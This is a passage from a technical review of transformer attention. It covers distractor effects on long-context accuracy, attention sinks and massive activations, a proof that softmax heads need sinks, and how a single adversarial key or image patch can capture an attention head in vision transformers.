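Liu also filled the same positions with statements in the same form as the evidence, each about a noun from a list of 51. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 11–21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the harm came from statements that gave a different code for the same noun. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models answered correctly 97–100% of the time when there were no such statements and 25–52% of the time when there was at least one.

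These figures overstate the effect of distraction, because a prompt with two codes for the river has no single right answer. Liu measures the loss as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the right code's probability falls, so a model that divides its probability evenly among k + 1 codes has a loss of log(k + 1). At 32,000 tokens, the context contained on average about 50 rival codes for the noun in question, so an even split would account for 3.9 of the measured loss of 4.8.

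Ghaffari and colleagues ran a test with the same problem, in which decoys among 50 sentences differed from the evidence only in the number. Gemma-3-4B scored 67% with one decoy, 33% with two and 7% with five, where guessing among the stated codes would give 50%, 33% and 17%. Each figure rests on 15 trials. (The ABCDigits test in Nakanishi's *Screening Is Enough* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by including the target item exactly once.)

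When the question has one right answer, similar distractors do much less harm. Ghaffari and colleagues gave models 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and asked for a fact such as the name of Stannis Baratheon's castle. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records were unrelated. When the other records had the same format but described other characters, accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude and 96.7% for GPT-4.1. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and about a third of its calls failed, leaving 36 valid answers in that condition. GPT-4.1 cited the correct record every time, even when its answer was wrong, so its few errors came after it had found the evidence.

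Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, varied the number of distractors and their similarity separately in five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. With the number fixed, greater similarity lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, where the distractors shared the topic but needed a different operation, and lowered it more on analogies, where they suggested a competing rule. It did not lower accuracy when names in the question identified the relevant passage. This fits the way near misses disproportionately affect the relevant key's weight.

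Comparisons at matched length also suggest that the content of irrelevant material lowers accuracy more than its length does. *Back to the Question* (2026) added irrelevant images to questions for three vision-language models. Five random images lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on average, while five black images lowered it by 3.2 points. Extra length thus explains about a quarter of the loss, although its share was larger on one of the five benchmarks. *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, includes a similar check on Qwen3-32B, the least robust model tested, and attributes nearly all of the decline to the distracting rules rather than the added length.

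### Position in the context

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answer best when the evidence is near the beginning or end of the context and worst when it is in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, add that large models reading natural text usually do best with evidence near the end. Moving the same evidence within the same text isolates the effect of position, because the number of keys and their content stay the same. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that in such a comparison, accuracy fell whenever the relevant text was far from the question, and fell most in autoregressive models, the usual kind, which write from left to right.

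The softmax formula contains no term for position, so any effect of position must come from the scores, the causal mask or what the model learned in training. Ghaffari and colleagues recorded how much weight Gemma-3-4B gave to each sentence when it answered. With 20 or 50 sentences, the ones at the two ends got more weight than the ones in the middle. With 100, the weight changed in a sharp step instead, perhaps because some of Gemma's layers attend only to nearby tokens. The model still returned the right code in all 30 trials, so uneven weights do not always lead to errors.

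Changing the position encoding can recover some accuracy. In the NoLiMa results above, STRING, a method that changes only how the model encodes positions, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 17.2% to 26.7% at 32,000 tokens but only from 36.7% to 38.0% at 4,000. Part of the decline with length on that test therefore comes from distance. Sentence order also affects accuracy. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled the sentences of a mathematics problem among those of its distractors, without adding any text, average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%.

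### Hiding the irrelevant text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to measure the effect of length by itself. They split short tasks into evidence and a question and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between them. To check that the models could still find the evidence, they separately asked for a word-for-word copy. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied the text exactly for 97% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy on those questions was 24.2 points lower.

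They then replaced the essays with whitespace, and later masked the filler so the model could not attend to it. In another variant, they put the whitespace before the evidence, leaving the evidence right next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with 30,000 tokens of filler. The first task is to add up three of 50 listed variables, and HumanEval is a programming test.

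| Model and task | Essays | Whitespace | Masked filler | Whitespace before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
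| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

With the filler masked, each head divides its weight among the same keys as in the short prompt. Accuracy still fell by 7.9 to 50 points, a drop that dilution cannot have caused. Visible text also affects accuracy. Mistral's drop was 42–77% smaller with masked filler than with visible essays, depending on the task, but Llama's was larger with masked filler in two of the four tasks. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

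But the masked tokens kept their positions, so the evidence remained 30,000 positions away from the question. Both models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which makes each score depend on the distance between two tokens. A long gap can therefore change the scores even with no competing keys. Placing the evidence next to the question closes the gap, but the whitespace is then visible and receives attention weight. No variant removes both the gap and the extra keys. In models of this type, removing both would restore practically the same calculation as in the short prompt, so any harm from length must come from the gap or the extra keys.

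Liu repeated the masking test and confirmed the effect on MMLU, where 30,000 masked tokens lowered two other models' scores by 11 to 18 points. In the code-finding task, though, masking 32,000 tokens of random numbers cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to 52%, while the same numbers didn't reduce accuracy when visible. The evidence was equally far away in both cases, so the masked gap itself caused the drop, probably because models are never trained on such gaps. Whitespace also lowered accuracy. With 4,096 tokens of it, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 36.0% on MMLU, compared with 57.5% with neutral text and 59.1% with no filler.

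The masking experiment shows that accuracy can fall without dilution, but ordinary long prompts have no empty gaps, so the cause may be different there. Liu's results do not show that length is harmless in general, because the code-finding task requires only copying and the MMLU test with neutral text stops at 4,096 tokens. Du and colleagues' tasks require the model to work with the evidence, and visible essays lowered accuracy in them every time. Du and colleagues recovered much of that loss by having Mistral copy out the evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt, which removes both the extra keys and the distance. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%.

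### Measuring and changing the weights

Liu also recorded attention weights during the code-finding task, using the eight heads in each model that gave the evidence the most weight in a short prompt. Across 126,473 trials with five models, the logarithm of the weight on the evidence explained 35–58% of the variation in the loss, and the logarithm of the prompt's length explained 2–8%. Most of the weight's predictive power came from prompts with conflicting codes. In prompts without a conflict, where losses were small, the weight explained only 2–10%. Liu did not alter the weights, so the result is a correlation.

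In the main example of *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a model has to continue "The capital of Germany is". Putting a short sentence about computers before the prompt lowered the model's logit for "Berlin" by 1.1, and a slightly longer sentence lowered it by 2.3. The larger drop makes "Berlin" ten times less likely relative to a word whose logit didn't change. Both sentences add only a few keys, and neither contains a rival answer.

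In each of five models, Kukreja and colleagues identified about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, that attended to the irrelevant text and also gave less support to the right answer. When the irrelevant text was added, part of these heads' attention weight moved to it from the question and the first token. The heads passed on some content from the irrelevant text, but most of the lost support came from weaker contributions by the rest of the prompt, as the rule for an added key predicts. Masking the irrelevant text in these heads alone recovered on average 57% of the lost accuracy on four tasks.

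Competition for weight in a few heads may therefore explain about half of the loss in these tests. Another of their experiments suggests that much of the harm is indirect. At the position where the model predicts its answer, they blocked all the middle-layer heads from reading the irrelevant text, and the output value for the right answer rose by at most 0.17. When they instead replaced those heads' outputs with those from a run without the irrelevant text, 41–90% of the loss disappeared. The irrelevant text must have reached these heads indirectly, for example through question tokens that earlier layers had already altered.

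### Training on distracting text

Models can learn to resist distraction without any change to the softmax. Yang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 30,000 problems, either with or without distractors. On problems of up to 15 steps that contained distractors, the model trained on clean problems got every step right 35.9% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the model trained with many distractors. Both models scored about 82% on clean problems. The benefit was smaller on problems longer than any in the training set, where the models scored 13.2% and 18.6%, respectively.

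A much larger model showed a similar gain. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report, documents that did not contain the answer lowered the model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%. Training on questions with irrelevant text reduced this loss to 10%. LLaDA, a diffusion model, writes by filling in placeholder tokens. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, about 100 surplus placeholders, or 5% of the input, sharply reduced its accuracy, and fine-tuning largely removed the effect.

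These gains are compatible with the limits on softmax weights. A GSM-DC problem is typically a few hundred tokens long. Among 500 keys, a margin of 6.2 gives one key half the weight. Training can widen margins that far, or it can make later layers filter out what irrelevant keys contribute.

### Results for recent models

In 2025, Du and colleagues found that commercial models handled whitespace better than small open ones. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost at most 7.0 points on any of the four tasks and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9. A Claude Sonnet model lost 4.8 to 6.0 points on three tasks but 67.6 on MMLU, and the paper does not explain this outlier.

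By 2026, moderate numbers of distractors had little effect on many models. In *QMFOL* (June 2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models that declined least when 20 irrelevant rules were added to each problem. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) added up to 128 irrelevant rules to four-step deductions. Qwen3.5-9B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3 27B still solved every problem with 128 added rules, while the older Llama-3.1-8B had dropped to 90% with 32. Some reasoning models also began to decline at the highest rule counts, so resistance to distractors does not simply increase with model size or reasoning training.

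Very long contexts remain harder. *GraphNIAH* (October 2026) tests reasoning over real-world graphs hidden in other text. Between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, and GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy the models had already lost by 200,000 tokens. Stronger models were available by the end of the year. The kind of filler text had no clear effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88% when the filler was essays and 72% when it was program code, but no two of the five kinds differed significantly.

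## Attention sinks: where weight goes when nothing is relevant

Many attention heads have a narrow function, such as linking a pronoun to a name, that doesn't apply to most tokens. Because a head's weights must sum to one, it still adds a weighted average of the values to those tokens' vectors.

Suppose 999 irrelevant keys all score 0 and, as the worst case, their values all have length 1 and point in the same direction. The head's output is then a vector of length 1 that has nothing to do with the query. Add one key that scores 12 and has a value of length 0.05. The exponential of its score is 162,755, while those of the others add up to 999, so it gets 99.4% of the weight. The output's length is now at most 0.994 × 0.05 + 0.006 × 1 = 0.056, about an eighteenth of what it was, so the head is effectively a no-op.

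The added key is an attention sink. Language models usually learn to use the first token this way. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's keys and values have much smaller norms than those of other tokens. Its scores are still high because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

A sink also competes with relevant keys. If one of the 999 keys scored 6, as in the running example, it would get only 0.25% of the weight. The head can pass on a relevant value only if the relevant key scores well above the sink or the query matches the sink less closely. A relevant key that scored 18 would get 99.8%.

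### Discovery in streaming models

Researchers had described such patterns since 2019, under names such as "null attention", according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*. The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, who found the effect while trying to save memory. A model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and they tried keeping only the most recent ones. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token; 1 is perfect.) Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

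The numerical example shows why the loss is so sudden. Removing the sink multiplies every remaining weight by 164 and raises the output from 0.056 to 1. This happens at the same time in every head that used the first token as a sink.

The number of initial tokens that must be kept varies by model. Falcon-7B recovered fully with one, while Llama-2-7B's perplexity fell from 3,360 to 11.9 with one and to 9.6 with four. Xiao and colleagues suspect that models spread the sink over several tokens when their training texts don't all begin with the same one. Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps four initial tokens and a window of recent ones, and numbers positions by their place in the cache. It ran stably on texts of 4 million tokens and was up to 22 times as fast as recomputing the window for each new token. The model still cannot use tokens that have been dropped from the cache.

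### How common sinks are

Later studies measure sinks in two ways. Gu and colleagues count the heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.3, and Barbero and colleagues count those that give it more than 0.8. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel average the weight itself in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), as did Qiu and colleagues in a 2025 study that Rizwan and colleagues quote.

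| Model | Measure | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Heads above 0.3 | 77% | Gu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | Heads above 0.3 | 97% | Gu and colleagues |
| LLaMA3-8B | Heads above 0.3 | 99% | Gu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Heads above 0.8 | 46% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Heads above 0.8 | 73% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Heads above 0.8 | 78% | Barbero and colleagues |
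| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Average weight, layers 4–11 | 56% | Ran-Milo and colleagues |
| A 15-billion-parameter model | Average weight, all layers | 47% | Rizwan and colleagues |

Sinks do not depend on meaningful text. When Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B random tokens, 91% of its heads still had one. When they repeated a single token throughout the input, the share fell to zero, because every position then has the same internal vector as the first and the weight spreads over all of them. They also found sinks in a model with only 14 million parameters.

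The sink measure falls as the text gets longer, as expected from dispersion. In the numerical example, the sink's weight drops from 99.4% among 1,000 keys to 94% among 10,000 and 14% among a million. A sink with a fixed score therefore protects the output only up to a certain length.

The sink is not always the first token. In vision models it is often a patch of plain background, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the token with the most weight at each step of the image generator SD3 was the first token less than 0.1% of the time.

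### A head with an on switch

Barbero and colleagues found that one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. Of the value vectors they plotted, the beginning-of-sequence token's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest. The head therefore changes a token's vector strongly after an apostrophe, and the sink lets it leave other tokens' vectors almost unchanged.

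*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turns this behaviour into a task and proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve it. Each sequence begins with a fixed token that has no content. The content of every later token is drawn from a continuous distribution, and one of these tokens, at a random position, is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding the first, and at every other position it must output zero.

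The theorem concerns a single attention layer with one head, a causal mask and no residual connection. For every ε and δ above zero, there is an error level η such that, if the model's worst-case error is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ it gives the first token a weight of at least 1 − ε at every non-trigger position.

Ordinary tokens need informative values because the trigger has to average them. At the silent positions, the output should be zero and those values would disturb it, so the weight there must go to a token whose value is nearly zero. The proof makes this precise by assuming that some silent position gives an ordinary token a weight of at least γ, even as η shrinks.

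1. The first token can attend only to itself, and its correct output is zero. Its value, after the output matrix, is therefore at most η long.
2. Take a sequence of just the first token and one ordinary token. The correct output is zero again, and no third value is present to cancel the ordinary token's. Its weight times the length of its value is therefore at most 2η.
3. More keys can only lower a softmax weight, so the limit carries over to longer sequences. It becomes 4η when a later token attends to the ordinary one. An ordinary token with weight γ thus has a value at most 4η/γ long. With an error of 0.001 and a weight of 10%, that is 0.04.
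4. Since content varies continuously and such tokens occur with a fixed probability, two of them must differ in just one content entry, and by more than some fixed amount.
5. Place each of these two tokens in turn between the first token and a trigger. The two correct averages differ by a fixed amount. The model's output, however, consists almost entirely of the trigger's value multiplied by a weight, because the other two values are nearly zero. Swapping the tokens can change the length of this output but not its direction. Content has at least two entries, and for at least one of them the correct averages differ in another direction. The model must therefore get one of the two wrong, which contradicts the assumption that its error can be as small as we like.

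These steps cover the positions before the trigger. Later positions need a separate argument because they can also attend to the trigger. They must give it almost no weight because its value vector has a large norm. The norm must be large because the model has to output the trigger itself when it is in second position. Moving the trigger to the end of the sequence then reduces the problem to the case already proved, since removing a key never lowers the weights on the others.

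When attention weights don't have to sum to a fixed total, the task needs no sink. Ran-Milo's counterexample is a head that computes each weight by applying ReLU, max(0, score), and dividing by the number of tokens after the first. Its query and key matrices produce a score of 1 when the query comes from the trigger and the key from any token but the first, and 0 otherwise. The output therefore equals exactly zero at silent positions and the average at the trigger. Some practical designs are also based on ReLU.

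### How far the theorem reaches

The proof uses two properties of the softmax: the weights always sum to at least some positive constant, and adding a key never raises an existing weight. Ran-Milo notes that it therefore covers any normaliser with both properties. Common sparse normalisers qualify because their weights still sum to one, even though some are zero. The proof does not directly apply to a normaliser that sharpens as the context grows, because adding a key can then raise the largest weight.

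Gu and colleagues found evidence that the fixed total matters. In models of about 60 million parameters, they replaced the exponential with a sigmoid, a function whose output lies between 0 and 1. When the weights still had to sum to one, 30% of heads formed sinks, compared with 0.4% without that requirement. Prediction quality was about the same.

The theorem is weaker for several layers. A stack of such layers still produces a weighted average of the original tokens, multiplied by one combined value matrix. If no layer has a sink, the second token keeps a weight of at least ε on itself in each of D layers, and so at least ε^D after all of them. This leads to the same contradiction, but it proves only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more silent positions. The argument also requires an error well below ε^D. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 10⁻⁴ with four layers and 10⁻³² with 32, so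 the result barely constrains the numerical behaviour of a deep network.

The limit to one head per layer also matters, because two heads with opposite value matrices could solve the task without a sink at any silent position. They could use identical weights at every silent position, so that their outputs cancel. At the trigger, one would average the context and the other would attend to the first token. Training still tends to produce sinks when the task can be solved without them. When Ran-Milo trained a network with two layers, two heads per layer and residual connections, all four heads developed strong sinks. In a network with four layers and four heads per layer, some heads had sinks and at least one did not.

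The theorem shows that a fixed total can force a sink, but other designs may develop one for different reasons. Ran-Milo cites work that found none in models based on Mamba, which mixes tokens without a softmax. However, *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token's share, on a comparable measure, rises with depth and dominates the final layers.

### Protection against over-mixing

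Barbero and colleagues suggest a reason why so many heads should be idle. Each attention layer averages tokens together, and too much averaging makes their vectors hard to tell apart, which they call over-mixing. They bound how strongly a token's final vector depends on another token's initial vector by adding up all paths between the two, each counted as the product of the attention weights along it. Weight on the first token is unavailable to these paths, because the first token attends only to itself and so receives nothing from the rest of the text.

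In a test on Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a prompt, for instance from "greatest" to "best", and followed the change through the layers. It spread much further when they removed the marker at the start of the text. The result fits their account, but the change may have spread further partly because removing the marker broke the model. In small models they had trained with a fixed marker, removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

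Their account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama 3.1 figures in the table agree with the first prediction. To test the second, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks hardly formed with contexts of 128 tokens and became common with longer ones. But a longer context also exposes each head to more irrelevant keys, so the need for no-ops alone could produce the same trend. The two explanations are compatible, because a sink lets one head do nothing, and a deep network may need many heads to do nothing to keep its tokens distinct.

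*Contribution Weights* (2026) argues that sinks do more than absorb weight. It finds that their values tend to point in the opposite direction from those of meaningful tokens, so they also cancel part of what those tokens still add to the output. In the numerical example, a sink value of length 0.05 pointing exactly opposite to the others would bring the output to zero at a sink weight of 95.2%. More weight on the sink would make the output longer again.

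### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Other work asks how a network produces the high score. In GPT-2, each head adds a learned constant vector, the query bias, to every query. The dot product of this bias with a key is the same for all queries, so it can give one key a high score from every position. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink to three components that work together:

- GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its tokens. The feed-forward network in the first layer, which processes each token separately, turns the vector for position 1 into one with three extremely large entries.
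- The key matrices of later layers pass these three entries on to the first token's keys.
- The query biases point in nearly the same direction as the resulting keys.

They tested this by altering the model as it processed 300 texts, each cut to 40 tokens, and measuring the average attention weight on position 1 from tokens in the second half of each text.

| Change to the model | Weight on position 1 |
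|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 56.1% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Replace position vector 1 with position vector 2 | 1.7% |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 55.7% |
| Remove the three large entries from the keys | 36.7% |
| Remove three random entries from the keys | 56.3% |

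The attention sink at position 1 requires the processed position signal, regardless of which word comes first. The other two components account for only part of the effect, since at least 25% of the weight stays on position 1 without them.

This circuit cannot be universal, because many models have no query biases and Gu and colleagues found sinks in models without position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training builds a sink from whatever components are available, which would explain why removing a single component rarely prevents sinks.

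### Massive activations

The three large entries in GPT-2 are massive activations, a few entries in a token's vector that are often thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). One or two early feed-forward blocks write them into the first token's vector, the residual connections carry them through the middle layers, and late blocks cancel them. Before each attention step, the model rescales the vector to a standard length. The huge entries make up almost all of the rescaled vector, so the first token's keys are nearly the same for every text. A head can form a sink by learning queries that match this nearly constant key.

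Massive activations also hardly depend on which word comes first. In seven models, Sun and colleagues found that at least 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. The first token attends only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same transformation to it in every text. Full stops and line breaks sometimes develop massive activations too, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

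However, sinks can exist without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different ways of rescaling the vectors. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and 46% of heads had sinks. The largest activation was only 92 in one variant, with sinks in 42% of heads, and 153 in another, with sinks in 61%. All three models predicted text about equally well. Massive activations are therefore one way to mark a token as the sink, and models learn another when the design suppresses them.

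### When sinks appear in training

Sinks tend to accompany successful training, though the results below do not show that they cause it. In Gu and colleagues' small models, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run and then became more common. They were weaker with low learning rates and disappeared when the training data was very limited. In Sun and colleagues' larger models, settings that worsened predictions mostly reduced the share of heads with sinks. Doubling the training data raised that share from 46% to 63%.

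Training also determines which token becomes the sink. Xiao and colleagues point out that the first token is the easiest choice because every later token can see it. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink mostly moved to the second. When they gave each head a spare learned key with a value of zero, the sink moved to that key. In a model tested for *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), however, the first token remained a sink in some heads alongside such a key. When Gu and colleagues gave the spare key a longer fixed value vector, the sink returned to the first token, whose value vector the model could still shorten. This is good evidence that a sink needs a value with little effect on the output.

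### Benefits and costs

A sink helps mainly by keeping irrelevant values out of the token's vector. It does not help the head tell relevant keys from irrelevant ones, because it takes the same fraction of weight from each. For the same reason, Rizwan and colleagues are misleading when they count all the weight on a sink as lost reading capacity. If a sink takes half the weight, every other contribution is halved, and a head can make up for that with value vectors twice as long.

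Models can perform well without attention sinks. Gu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model with unnormalised sigmoid attention had almost no sinks and a loss of 3.10, compared with 3.07 for softmax. Learned output gates can also remove most sinks. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* found that interfering with the sinks in SD3 did not reduce image quality.

Massive activations cause the clearest problem. Engineers often quantise a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits, to save memory and time. Eight bits allow 256 levels. If these are evenly spaced between −3,818 and 3,818, they are 30 apart, and an ordinary activation of 1 rounds to zero. If the largest activation is 92, they are only 0.7 apart. Practical methods can treat extreme values separately, but that adds complexity. Sun and colleagues removed most of the massive activations and kept the sinks, so a designer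 can avoid much of this problem without giving up no-ops.

Sinks also distort attention maps, the pictures of weights that researchers use to study what a model attends to. In GPT-2, more than half of the weight in an averaged map falls in a single bright column for the first token. Removing that column and rescaling the rest preserves the ratios between the other weights, but it makes a head that gives other tokens 2% of its weight look as active as one that gives them 98%.

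## How one adversarial key can capture a head

A single key can take nearly all of a head's weight, as an attention sink does. The sink does little harm because its value vector has a small norm. An adversarial key can take the weight in the same way but contribute a harmful value.

Let Z again be the sum of the exponentials of the existing scores. A new key with score s takes half the weight when e^s = Z, so at temperature 1 the capture threshold is

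s = log Z.

In the running example Z is 1,402.4, so the threshold is 7.25, only 1.25 above the relevant key's score. The new key needs a score of log Z + log(a / (1 − a)) to get a share a of the weight, which is 9.4 for 90% and 11.8 for 99%. If k adversarial keys have equal scores, each needs a score of only log(Z / k) for their combined share to reach half. With ten keys that score is 4.94, which is below the relevant key's score, and with a hundred it is 2.64.

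Dilution takes the same half of the weight through numbers. It would need about 1,400 extra keys with a score of 0, where capture needs one key with a score of 7.25. A long context actually makes capture harder, because the threshold rises from 6.0 with ten keys to 7.25 with a thousand and 13.8 with a million. This is little comfort, since by then the relevant key has only 0.04% of the weight. An attention sink also raises the threshold. Adding one with a score of 12 to the running example moves it from 7.25 to 12.0. (Other normalisers have different thresholds, and some have none.)

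Under the update rule, an added key with weight a changes the output by a (v_new − output_old), so the change is at most 2aR if no value is longer than R. Suppose again that all values have length 1 and the irrelevant ones point in random directions, which gives an output of length 0.29. If an adversarial key takes half the weight and its value points the opposite way, the output has length 0.36 in the wrong direction. With a value of zero, the same key would still halve the relevant value's contribution.

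### What limits the score

The lengths of the token vectors, and how much the query and key matrices stretch them, limit a single score as well as the score spread. An attacker cannot raise the score simply by making the input larger, because normalisation layers rescale every token's vector before it reaches the head. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) points out that the maximum length then depends only on the network's learned parameters. In BERT and GPT-2, whose token vectors have 768 entries, the length is about √768 ≈ 27.7 before the learned rescaling.

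This limit is very loose. Castin and colleagues used the token lengths and the query and key matrices of trained BERT and GPT-2 models to calculate a quantity on the order of 100 to 1,000. Two suitably chosen vectors can produce a score this large, which is far above both the capture threshold and the widest score spread in the Gemma measurements, 32.74.

In practice, an attacker faces tighter limits, because they can choose only the pixels or words, which the earlier layers turn into vectors. A key also scores highly only for queries that point in roughly the same direction, so one key can capture a head for every token only if the queries share a direction.

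### How fast the weights and outputs can change

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Many papers assumed a constant of 1 for the softmax, but Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that it is 1/2 at temperature 1 for all the usual ways of measuring the change. One case follows directly from the derivative. If every score changes by a small amount of at most ε, weight i changes by at most ε times

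a_i (1 − a_i) + the sum of a_i a_j over all other keys j = 2 a_i (1 − a_i).

This factor is largest, at 1/2, when a_i is 1/2, so if no score changes by more than 0.1, no weight changes by more than 0.05. Nair gives an example that reaches the maximum, in which one key scores log(n − 1) and the rest score 0, putting the high-scoring key exactly at the capture threshold. Raising an adversarial key's score from 2 below the threshold to 2 above it increases the key's weight from 12% to 88%.

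The bound covers changes in the scores, but each score is a product of two vectors that both depend on the input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the whole operation has no global Lipschitz constant. Their proof is easiest to follow if each token is a single number, the score of two tokens is their product, and each token serves as its own value. Suppose the tokens are 0, R and −R. The token 0 has a score of 0 with all three, so its output is their average, 0. If it moves slightly away from 0, its scores with R and −R move in opposite directions, and its output changes at a rate of about 2R²/3, the variance of the three tokens. With R = 100, a change of 0.001 in the input moves the output by about 6.7. The rate has no upper limit because R can be arbitrarily large.

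Self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded, as they are after a normalisation layer. Castin and colleagues proved that this constant then grows at most like √n with the number of tokens n, until n becomes extremely large. It can grow this fast when a single token captures most queries. If that token receives nearly all the weight from all n queries, moving its value a short distance moves every output by about the same distance, so the combined change is about √n times as large.

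In BERT, with inputs of up to 100 tokens, the measured rate grew roughly like n^(1/4) for ordinary text and like √n for vectors constructed as a worst case. In trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because the lengths of the token vectors varied with the length of the text. The worst-case vectors went straight into the attention layer, so the experiment does not show that any real text produces them.

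*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) derives a bound that also depends on the attention weights. If a₁ and a₂ are the two largest weights, the softmax contributes a factor of at most a₁(1 − a₁ + a₂). This is 0.21 in the running example, rises to 0.32 when an adversarial key reaches the threshold, and falls to 0.01 when that key has 99% of the weight. The factor is small both when one key has nearly all the weight and when many keys share it evenly.

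A head that attends sharply to the relevant key barely responds to a slight change in another token because the factor is small. A large change can still push that token's score past the threshold.

### Adversarial patches in vision models

An attacker can easily make large changes to a single token in an image. In a vision transformer, each token typically covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels, so anyone who controls one square controls one key. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) studied how far such an adversarial patch can redirect attention when the attacker has full access to the model.

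They began with a single artificial head. Every entry of every token came from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplied a token by −w and the key matrix multiplied it by w. The attacker could change each entry of the first token by at most ε, and succeeded if at least 95% of queries gave that token at least 99% of their weight. The required ε fell under three conditions:

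- larger query and key matrices (larger w)
- more entries per token (larger d)
- tokens whose average is further from zero (larger |μ|)

A short calculation explains all three. When μ is positive, the queries cluster around −wμ in every entry and the keys around wμ. Lowering each entry of the first token by ε moves its key towards the queries and raises its average score by w²με√d. With four times as many entries, the attacker therefore needs to change each one by only about half as much. If μ is zero, the queries have no common direction and the average gain is zero.

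Trained vision models meet these conditions. Their tokens have hundreds of entries, and their normalisation layers add learned offsets that move the average away from zero. Training also increases the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, which is the most they can stretch a vector. In the first layer of ViT-B, this value rose from 0.8 to 61 during training. In DeiT-B, a model of the same size with a different training procedure, it reached 175. By the sixth layer, the values were 4.8 and 29.

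Ordinary robustness tests can miss this weakness. They adjust a patch step by step, following the gradient of the model's error. A patch can affect a head's output through its value or through the attention weights, and Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller. As in training, the gradient reaching a score shrinks when its key has little weight, so the search improves the patch's value but does little to change its key. Lovisotto and colleagues added an objective that rewards high scores before the softmax, where the gradient does not shrink in this way.

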